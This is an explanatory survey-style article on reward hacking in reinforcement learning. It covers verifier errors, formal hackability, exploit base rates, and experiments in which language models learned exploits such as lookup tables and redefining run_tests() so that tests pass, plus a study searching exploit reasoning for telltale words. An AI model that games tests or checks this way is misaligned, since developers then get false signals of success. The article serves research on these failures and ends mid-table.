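# Local Shortcut Learning Under an Imperfect Evaluator: How a Narrow Exploit Comes to Be Rewarded

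## Background: evaluators, rewards and shortcuts

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system produces some behaviour, a scoring procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after initial training on text, mostly to improve the models at mathematics, programming and multi-step work on a computer. The reward is rarely a perfect measure of what the developers want. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where training raises the score without the intended task being done. Local shortcut learning is a narrow form of reward hacking in which the system learns a trick that works against one scoring procedure, often only in one set of tasks.

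### One pass through the training loop

One small programming task is to write a function that returns the number of primes below n. The prompt includes three unit tests, which are short programs that call the function on a fixed input and compare the result with an expected value. The inputs are 10, 20 and 100, with expected values of 4, 8 and 25.

The policy is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. At each step, the training program draws a prompt from a set of tasks and samples several responses, say eight, called rollouts, from the policy. Here a rollout is one short program, but in a task with tools it can be a long episode of opening files, running commands and editing code. The evaluator then scores every rollout. It can be a learned reward model (a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer),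 another AI system acting as judge, or a checking program. The three tests are a checking program that returns pass or fail, which is called a verifier. The environment consists of the tasks and their tools, files and evaluator.

The last step, the update, changes the policy's parameters so that rollouts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the calculation for one update algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. Whether the update makes a rollout more or less likely, and how strongly, depends on the rollout's group-relative advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The loop then repeats with rollouts from the updated policy.

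Suppose the eight programs turn out like this:

| What the program does | Rollouts | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the primes below n | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Counts the primes up to and including n | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns 4, 8 or 25 for the three test inputs and 0 for anything else | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crashes, or counts 1 as a prime | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The proxy reward is the score the evaluator gives. The true reward is the score a perfect judge of the intended task would give, which is unavailable during training. The two differ in the middle rows. The program in the second row is wrong whenever n is prime (for n = 7 it returns 4 instead of 3), but none of the three test inputs is prime, so the program passes. The program in the third row is a lookup table that does no counting. Both are accepted errors, meaning wrong responses that the evaluator passes. Two of the four accepted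 programs are accepted errors, so the hacked share in this group is one half.

Both are also exploits, meaning behaviours that earn proxy reward through a systematic error of the evaluator without doing the intended task. An error is systematic when it depends on some property of the response, so that a policy can learn to trigger it. Here, any program that returns 4, 8 and 25 on those inputs will pass at every step. A faulty test server that passed one program in a hundred at random would also produce accepted errors, but a policy could not earn more from them by changing how it writes programs. The lookup table is the clearer exploit because it skips the counting altogether, and it is the example from here on.

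The update reinforces the lookup table as strongly as the two correct programs, because all three have a proxy reward of 1. This can happen without any intention to cheat, as long as the policy sometimes produces such a program and the evaluator gives it the same score as a correct one.

### Shortcuts in classifiers, and what changes when the learner makes its own data

The term "shortcut" in this discussion comes from work on image and text classifiers. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many seemingly separate failures of neural networks had the same source. A network learns a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmark but fails when conditions change. One classifier recognised cows well only when they stood on grass. Another detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from the hospitals it had trained on but did surprisingly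 badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that dataset: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when they broke the link between position and category. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot distinguish these three rules, because all of them work on it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that solves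 the training data and new data of the same kind, but fails on data that differ systematically, where the intended rule would still work.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" extends the idea to reinforcement learning, using the example of a Tetris-playing program that paused the game to avoid losing. The extension holds up, but the training data come from a different source, and this has large consequences. A classifier learns from a dataset collected beforehand, so the grass is in the cow photographs from the start and appears again in every pass over the data. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses it learns from. If it never samples a lookup table, no lookup table earns a reward, even if one would easily pass the three tests. Once the policy has sampled one and the update has reinforced it, the next batch of rollouts will tend to contain more of them. This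 is why the base rate of an exploit, the probability that the policy produces it before any reward has reinforced it, matters so much in reinforcement learning. The base rate has no close counterpart in the star-and-moon experiment.

In the running example, "shortcut" can refer to the program or to the policy's learned behaviour. The lookup table is a shortcut because it fails on other inputs, such as n = 50, for which it returns 0. The policy's tendency to write lookup tables is a shortcut because it can fail in a different environment. If the prompt hides the tests, the policy has no expected values to copy and the tendency gets no reward. A local shortcut is an exploit of this second kind, learned against one evaluator or environment, that does not work elsewhere or that the policy does not try elsewhere.

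### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Write P(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π over all prompts and responses, and T(π) for its average true reward. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

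P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The three tests are hackable in this sense. Suppose one policy writes a correct prime counter 40% of the time and the lookup table 5% of the time, and otherwise fails the tests. Its proxy return is 0.45 and its true return is 0.40. A second policy writes the correct program 20% of the time and the table 75% of the time, which raises the proxy return to 0.95 and lowers the true return to 0.20.

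An incomplete proxy can be harmless, though. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on the proxy while being strictly worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the first is worth 1 to the owner and the second is worth 2. In this example, omitting rooms from the proxy is safe as long as their combined value to the owner is no more than that of each room the proxy still rewards.

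That safety depends on the robot having only a few fixed plans to choose from. It nearly vanishes once policies can mix behaviours with any probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which says that on any set of policies rich enough to allow small changes in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all the policies identically. It also explains this geometrically: unless the two returns always increase in the same direction, some small change to the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. In the prime-counting task, for example, moving one percentage point of probability from correct programs and one from failing programs to the lookup table raises the proxy return by a point and lowers the true return by a point.

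For finite sets of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, given a mild extra condition that the 2026 paper found missing from the original statement. But a language model's probabilities can shift by small amounts in a great many directions, which is much closer to the case without this guarantee.

By this standard, practically every real evaluator is hackable, so we can infer little about any particular training run from that label alone. Skalse and colleagues ask only whether a bad step exists, and explicitly assume nothing about the path that training takes. Whether training takes that step is an empirical question. They cite an early test by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built imperfect proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

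*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a stricter criterion, based on the outcome of training. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, optimising for the proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy has a lower true return than the base policy. If the first policy above is the base, the second meets this criterion, because its true return is 0.20 and the base's is 0.40. A third policy that writes the correct program 50% of the time and the lookup table 45% of the time does not meet it. Nearly half of its accepted programs are lookup tables, but its true return is 0.50, which is higher than the base's.

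The disagreement is about what to measure, and the hacked share is more informative for following a single exploit through training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training against checkers such as unit tests), relates this share to the returns. If p is the fraction of responses the verifier accepts and q is the hacked share, the fraction of responses that are correct is p(1 − q). Acceptance can therefore rise while correctness falls, if q grows fast enough to outweigh the gain in p. An exploit can also spread while real performance improves, as with the third policy.

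### Two cases from games

The best-known example is an agent that OpenAI researchers trained in 2016 on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the in-game score as the reward. They had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. But the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 such accounts, many told first-hand by the researchers involved, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been placed slightly differently or the track had had no lagoon. The shortcut was very local, since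 it depended on the layout of one course as much as on the reward function.

A more recent case in the same collection indirectly involves a language model. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained agents on NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, with an extra reward distilled from a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, which takes fighting, planning and long survival. Their agent was scored as successful in 40% of attempts, far above earlier methods, but the researchers found that it was staying on the first level, where it hunted, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating it causes hallucination, which makes every monster on the screen change its appearance at random at each step. Sooner or later a nearby monster would look like the Oracle, and the evaluator checked only whether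 an Oracle symbol stood next to the agent.

This case is useful because the faulty check was already there when earlier algorithms trained on the same task, and none of them found it. Dharna and colleagues guess that the reward derived from the language model made the agent explore further and run into a rare game mechanic, but they report no experiment that isolates the cause. Whatever the cause, an exploitable error can exist for years before an agent discovers how to exploit it.

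### From a local shortcut to something broader

The phrase "local shortcut learning" comes from *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, an April 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues. They call it the "empirical starting point" of a longer progression. In this progression, a trick tied to one task may broaden into a general habit of pursuing whatever evaluators reward, and then into behaviour that responds to the evaluation process itself. Meanwhile, developers repair the evaluator and the policy adapts to the repairs.

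Wang and colleagues offer the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain the whole progression. An evaluator compresses a rich human objective into a simple score, so very different behaviours, such as a working prime counter and a lookup table, can receive the same reward. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards whichever behaviour is easier to produce, and repeated rounds of training and repair can leave the policy and evaluator with shared blind spots. The hypothesis works well for sorting known cases but is loose as a prediction, because compression alone doesn't determine which blind spot a given policy will find, or whether it will find one at all. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising under such compression, which is hard to reconcile with its absence in four settings out of nine.

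A better grip on any particular exploit comes from taking the process apart, since it can stop at several places:

1. Can a policy exploit the error? The evaluator has to pass some kind of wrong response reliably enough for training to pick up the pattern. Three visible tests do that for lookup tables.
2. Does the policy ever sample the exploit? The Oracle check in NetHack was just as faulty before anyone trained an agent that ate the mold.
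3. Does the update amplify it? An exploit that turns up once in ten thousand rollouts competes with correct solutions and with other errors, and it may die out.
4. How far does it reach? A policy that has learned to return expected values may do so only where it can see the tests, or the behaviour may carry over to other tasks.

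## Which errors of an evaluator can be exploited

The safety of training against an evaluator depends mostly on whether its errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. An evaluator that errs often can therefore be safer to train against than one that errs rarely.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose first that there is no pattern. A verifier passes a wrong response with probability a, the false-positive rate, and fails a correct one with probability b, the false-negative rate. Nothing else about the response affects those chances. A wrong response then scores a on average, and a correct one scores 1 − b. If r is the true reward, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, one line covers both cases:

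expected score = a + (1 − a − b) × r

The constant a cancels out when training subtracts the group's mean. The gap between correct and wrong responses remains, but it has shrunk from 1 to 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index.

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the index is 0.7. When half the rollouts in a group are correct, the mean score is 0.55. Correct rollouts average 0.35 above the mean and wrong ones 0.35 below. With a perfect verifier both distances would be 0.5, so the signal keeps 70% of its size, and correct rollouts still score higher on average. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that this scaling is exact when training only subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the group-relative advantage does, introduces another factor.

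Several researchers have concluded that training tolerates a lot of this noise. In the theory from *Rate or Fate?* (Rad and colleagues, 2026), as Gupta and Joshi summarise it, learning slows when the index is positive, drifts when it is zero, and collapses when it is negative, because wrong answers then score better on average than correct ones. The paper's experiments on code generation matched the theory, although accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting correct ones at the same index. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, which leaves an index of only 0.2. The language model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise.

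Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the dataset MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), each with three unit tests. With probability p, they inverted every test result for a group of rollouts. A full inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so the average update is 1 − 2p times the clean one. On held-out problems, the trained models scored within 1 percentage point of the noise-free runs at noise rates up to 20%, and about 2 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at noise rates of 40% and above.

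The formula also fails to predict some of the limits. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the rewards, although the index was still 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model already suits the task. How the errors are grouped also seems to matter. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual rollouts rather than whole groups, at a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though they ran this setting only twice.

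All three tolerance results assume that the evaluator's errors are random, so there is no pattern to learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) identifies this assumption as the weak point of this literature. Plesner and colleagues even redraw the noise each time a problem comes up, and they say that their controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots in a verifier.

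### When a policy can learn to trigger an error

A false-positive rate is an average over the wrong responses the policy happens to produce. Suppose the tests in the prime-counting task catch 95 of every 100 wrong programs and pass the other five, all of them lookup tables. Then a = 0.05, and if the tests never fail a correct program, the index is high, at 0.95. If half the rollouts are correct, the mean score is 0.525.

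If those accepted errors were random, each wrong program would average 0.05, far below the mean, and training would make all of them less likely. But a lookup table scores 1 every time, which puts it 0.475 above the mean, the same as a correct program. If lookup tables later make up 60 of every 100 wrong programs, a rises from 0.05 to at least 0.6 with no change to the tests. In Egashira and colleagues' definition, the rates of random errors stay constant during training, while the rates of systematic errors can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid them.

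Gupta and Joshi call a systematic error exploitable when it passes wrong answers and the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Spelled out, that makes three conditions:

- The error is systematic. Its trigger might be a format, a phrase or a particular wrong output.
- The error passes wrong answers. Systematic rejections also shape behaviour, but differently. Policies have learned to add a box around the final answer to satisfy Math-Verify, a checker that otherwise rejected correct work. This changes the presentation, and a wrong answer gains nothing from it.
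- The trigger is within the policy's reach and works reliably. In one of the planted-error experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

A model may fail to find an error in a grader even if the grader makes that error every time. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, corrupted the correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks in known ways and ran them through each task's grader. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to a result that had "not a number" in place of the location of every optimum. But when Rajan had an AI model attack the same tasks, it did not find a way past any of these five graders.

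Errors in the answer key are harder to classify. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training on keys made from the base model's own wrong answers. The policy earned 149% more reward on average than with correct keys, because it was already inclined to give those answers, and training entrenched its mistakes. A key of arbitrary numbers would also accept wrong answers, but the policy would almost never give them. Gupta and Joshi place the model's own mistakes among the errors a policy cannot exploit, which seems too strict, since these mistakes meet the three conditions. They are very narrow, though, because each wrong answer earns reward on only one question and no single habit earns it on all of them.

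### What accepted errors look like

Programs that handle only the tested cases can pass a test suite with thin coverage. Rajan found the lookup table again in SWE-bench Pro V2, a 2026 benchmark of programming tasks. One task requires a query rewriter, but a table of the 16 queries in the tests passed. Another requires a security flag that rejects untrusted arguments, but a version that rejected only the two arguments in the tests also passed.

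Checkers that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. The rule-based mathematics checkers that Gupta and Joshi cover reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often over formatting or notation, but when they accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time. One checker does consistently accept answers that are off by one when the reference answer is 10,000 or more, so it would pass 12,346 when the correct answer is 12,345. A policy would gain little from this, since getting that close usually takes nearly as much work as solving the problem.

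Helff and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a checker with a more exploitable gap. The task is to find a logical rule that explains how some examples are labelled, but the checker evaluates only the labels a response predicts. Models trained with reinforcement learning listed the labels one by one without finding any rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

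A learned reward model can learn to reward whatever tended to accompany human approval in its training examples. Wang and colleagues list verbosity, formatting and an authoritative tone, and give the example of a fabricated argument that gets the same score as a valid proof. Gupta and Joshi report a measurement of this problem for process reward models, which score each step of a solution. After researchers trained a policy against one of these models, rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, which means that part of the gain had depended on wording.

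A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria, and an AI judge decides which ones a response meets. The judge might credit an answer with naming the dose that requires emergency care when the answer only warns that overdoses are dangerous. According to the survey, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, measured against a panel of stronger models. The rubric can also omit something important, which a more accurate judge cannot fix because it applies the same incomplete list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud et al., 2026) trained a policy with a strong judge, and other judges that did not use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

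AI judges without a rubric have accepted responses that contain no answer. Zhao and colleagues, in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, got judges to approve a response that consisted of a single colon. Gupta and Joshi report average false-positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o on responses that were only single symbols or stock openings. Both models date from 2024, so current judges may do better. Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine frontier models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

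### How common accepted errors are

By a widely quoted figure, incorrect solutions can pass the tests for 28.5% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects. The figure comes from the first version of Rajan's audit, which covered 49 of the tasks. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, write deliberately incorrect patches and ran each one against the project's own tests. In nine tasks, an incorrect patch passed on the first attempt. In five more, one passed after two further rounds in which the model could see why its earlier patches had failed.

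Rajan has since corrected the rate to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks, because on three of the original 14 tasks, only patches that contained the correct fix had passed. The older figure still circulates, including in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

Even the corrected rate depends heavily on the definition and the attacker. It falls to 8.2% if a patch counts as wrong only when it misbehaves on inputs that the bug report describes. With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rises to 57% (28 of the 49 tasks) in one run, but this attacker saw 30 lines of the correct fix. Without those lines, the rate was 32.0%, which is the fairer comparison for training because a policy doesn't see the reference solution. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

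These rates describe what a determined attacker can get past the tests. Ordinary attempts contain far fewer accepted errors, as Rajan's later audits show:

| What Rajan counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 tasks that passed a deliberate attack | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 tasks that passed a deliberate attack | 9 of 112 | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks that passed a deliberate attack | 2 of 62 | 3.2% |
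| Wrong fixes among rewarded attempts in the SWE-smith training data | 324 of 5,016 | 6.5% |
| Wrong fixes among rewarded attempts sampled from the Open-SWE-Traces training data | 9 of 384 | 2.3% |
| Wrong fixes among passing patches from five leading models on DeepSWE 1.1 | 12 of 1,344 | 0.9% |

AI models alone judged which attempts were wrong in these later audits. Rajan treats the counts as lower bounds, so the true rates could be much higher. Another tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, but it used different models and a different rule for what counts as wrong.

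Pass rates alone can't show which errors are exploitable. In the first version of the paper, Rajan reported that 134 submitted models did 14.1 points better on tasks flagged as hackable than on others, and took this as confirmation. But randomly chosen flags produce a gap that large 8% of the time, and most of the gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass at all. Repairs also need to be checked. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to close the loopholes, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed the correct solution, so an evaluator using them would have rejected correct solutions instead of accepting wrong ones.

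An evaluator's measured error rate can also become inaccurate as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

### Training on naturally leaky tests

A policy may or may not learn to exploit the holes in a test suite. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data. The experiment used the original MBPP tests, which average about three per problem. A later project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 extra tests per problem.

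Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems, rewarding one set of runs for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra tests. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 held-out problems using the extra tests.

The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had almost no measurable effect on held-out performance. The models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with an upper bound of 0.75, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance. The inflation was also predictable before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems where this check found a leak, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with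 2.1% on the other problems.

Not all of those programs were wrong, because the extra tests also have faults. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 programs and judged 47.57% to be incorrect, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In two other model families, the shares were 45.37% and 62.78%. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it establishes that the leaky tests regularly rewarded incorrect programs.

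*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a report on training models for mathematics and programming, describes a worse outcome. Test accuracy dropped suddenly midway through training after the developers mixed in unfiltered problems, some with tests weak enough to accept incorrect programs. Zhang's result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programs, so it doesn't rule out such damage in larger models or longer runs.

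In Zhang's data, the accepted errors did not spread, even though they met all three conditions. The same wrong program passed every time, and the policy wrote such programs from the first step. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the update favoured only wrong programs. Yet wrong programs' share of all rewarded programs stayed roughly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps in the other two families showed no growth either, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

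Zhang's explanation is that training kept selecting mistakes the models already made. The untrained models also produced the same wrong outputs on most of the problems with persistent leaks. The bugs had little in common. On the problem with the most accepted errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different. This may be why the models formed no general habit. A bug that passes the tests for one problem usually doesn't help with another, whereas a lookup table works on every problem with visible tests.

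## How an exploit is first sampled

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has sampled it. In Zhang's experiment, the models wrote incorrect programs that passed the leaky tests even before training. More elaborate exploits, such as replacing the function that runs the tests, are much rarer at first, and a training run may end before the policy samples one.

### How long the wait is

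Let p be the base rate of an exploit, averaged over the training tasks. If rollouts are independent, the probability that N of them include at least one exploit is

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the first exploit arrives after 1/p rollouts on average. With 256 rollouts per step, this gives:

| Base rate p | Average wait in rollouts | Average wait in steps | Chance of at least one exploit in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
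| 0.0009 | 1,100 | 4 | over 99.9% |
| 0.00029 | 3,400 | 13 | over 99.9% |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 390 | 40% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 3,900 | 5% |

If p is one in a million, 19 out of 20 runs of 200 steps would end without an exploit. The same faulty evaluator could therefore look safe in one project and fail within minutes in another. Because p ranges over several orders of magnitude, small changes before reinforcement learning can matter a lot. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that exploits making up as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data were enough for the behaviour to resurface later.

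Rates this low are hard to measure. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured the rate of 0.00029 on OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b at the start of an experiment described below. The estimate is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, which is compatible with rates from about 0.000024 to 0.00072, so the average wait could be between 5 and 160 steps. Finding no exploits in 10,000 attempts would not have ruled out a rate of 0.0003, which means a wait of 13 steps.

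The formula also treats every rollout as one attempt. In a long episode, a policy can try something, see the result and try something else. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that played a series of text games while remembering the earlier ones. They often needed several games to find an exploit, then almost always reused it, without any training in between. If each rollout includes 20 such attempts, the number of rollouts before the exploit first appears can be up to 20 times smaller.

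p can also change as the policy learns other things. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a simple case in which the starting policy gives the best responses a decent probability, but that probability falls while the average reward rises. The same could happen to an exploit if early training strongly favours honest solutions. Training could also raise p if the exploit shares some feature with responses that earn reward for other reasons.

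### What theory says about sparse rewards

Theorists who study exploration usually have correct solutions in mind, but their mathematics applies equally to any response that scores well. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) relates the difficulty of exploration to coverage, which measures how well the base model's probabilities cover the good responses. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a worst-case version of what it calls the folklore intuition that "policy learning methods cannot explore". The theorem's barrier is a lack of information, so a better update rule would not remove it without further assumptions about the task.

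A simpler model shows how steep the cost can be. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed a learner that picks a number and earns reward for landing near a target. If the reward changes smoothly with distance, starting ten times farther away adds only a little to the learning time. If the reward is almost zero except close to the target, the average update is tiny until the learner begins to hit it. Let d be the starting distance divided by the effective width of the target, which includes the learner's own random exploration. The learning time then grows roughly as

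e^(d²/2) / d²

By their exact formula, moving the target from four widths away to six makes learning almost 9,000 times slower.

The time grows more slowly, with the cube of the distance, when the learner also has to adapt its choice to widely varying inputs, because its errors spread out its guesses and some land near the target. But a competing source of reward can prevent learning. When Vastola and colleagues added a penalty for effort, the learner could settle on doing almost nothing and never reach the target. Honest solutions might have a similar effect on an exploit, because a policy that already earns reward by solving the tasks gets little push towards anything else.

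This learner is very different from a language model. It takes one action per episode, and the analysis averages over infinitely many tiny updates, so it leaves out the single lucky sample that starts many real exploits. Nobody knows how to measure the distance between a program that counts primes and one that uses a lookup table, either. But for both this learner and language models, an exploit that almost works gets no reward when the reward is pass-or-fail, so near misses don't steer the policy toward the exploit.

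### Two attempts with opposite results

Researchers who study reward hacking often want exploits to emerge through training alone, but this doesn't always happen. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed attempt. The group built djinn, a library of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether the program works. The easiest exploits only require a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the verifier computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it gives to the submitted program, so the program can change the inputs to ones with known answers. Every prompt contained a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

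EleutherAI trained mainly Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It gave the models either a single attempt or repeated attempts with feedback, and it varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one published run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstates how much the model learned to exploit the verifier, because many of the supposed exploits were honest attempts with bugs that passed weak tests.

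Another environment produced an exploit in every run without a countermeasure. It used 992 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), but not the fact that a submission could replace this function by defining its own version. Before training, the model exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses.

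Each training step used 16 rollouts on each of 16 problems, 256 in total. After 80 to 100 steps, programs that passed only because of a fake test function outnumbered correct ones. After 200 steps, the models used the exploit in about 79% of responses to held-out problems, even though the researchers had renamed the test function. Models trained without the loophole stayed at about 0%.

Most of those 80 to 100 steps were probably spent amplifying the exploit rather than waiting for it to appear. At a rate of 0.0009, the first attempt should appear after about four steps, and 80 steps would contain about 18 attempts even if training did nothing to encourage them. The first full exploit may have come somewhat later, because the rate includes failed attempts and correct programs that happened to define the function.

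### What could explain the difference

Nobody has varied the features of these two set-ups one at a time, and EleutherAI gives no base rate for its failed runs. Some explanations still fit the evidence better than others.

Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since the smallest of the three models was the one that learned an exploit. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily extend a tendency to exploit from one problem to others, and its fine-tuning experiments suggest the same. That would be a handicap with 26 different exploits, but it would hardly matter in the LeetCode environment, where the same trick worked on every problem.

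Having many exploits also means each one takes longer to appear. If djinn's 26 kinds of exploit were spread evenly, each would get about 10 of the 256 rollouts in a step. An exploit with a rate of 0.0009 on its own problems would then take about 113 steps to appear instead of four. EleutherAI varied the mix of exploits in its original runs without success, which is some evidence against this explanation.

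A newer result supports it, however. In August 2026, EleutherAI built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* by training Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about exploits. When prompted for exploits, this model produced them in 2.1% of responses, compared with 0.9% for the standard model. Most were of the three kinds that the standard model already favoured. Reinforcement learning on problem sets rich in those three kinds moved the model to almost total exploitation within tens of steps, but training on sets where they were diluted did not. The starting model was the same, so the mix of problems probably caused the difference, though this model was built to be prone to exploitation.

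The LeetCode exploit may also have been easier to sample by chance. Programmers often write a test function next to their solution, and the LeetCode prompt supplied the function's name. A correct program that defined its own run_tests() still earned full reward, so training could make defining the function more common before the tests became empty. In the LeetCode runs, the share of programs defining the function rose with the share of full exploits. Few of djinn's exploits have such a harmless first stage. For example, a program has no ordinary reason to contain a magic string in a comment, even though inserting one is easy.

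Results for another model also suggest that the environment matters as much as the model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained GPT-OSS-120b on programming contest problems with three available exploits. The model had already seen synthetic documents describing the exploits, but it did not learn to use them in either of the two runs whose prompts left them out. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov never told the same model about any exploits, but it found its first ones fairly easily. They used more varied coding environments and a curriculum designed to encourage exploration. Their other model, Kimi K2.5, found exploits in some of these environments but never in one called SWE-Fixer, where GPT-OSS-120b learned to make the test framework skip every test.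 A base rate therefore describes a policy in a particular environment, and a rate measured in one environment is little evidence of the rate in another.

### Accidents or plans

A policy might produce its first exploit by luck while trying to solve the task, or it might work out what the evaluator checks and aim for that. In the second case, developers may find warning signs in the reasoning that precedes the exploit.

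EleutherAI examined this in a later study. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits, saved checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages), and tested them on kinds of exploit that were not in the examples. It then searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass":

| Checkpoint | Exploits found | Share without exploit-related words | Median position of the first such word |
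|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
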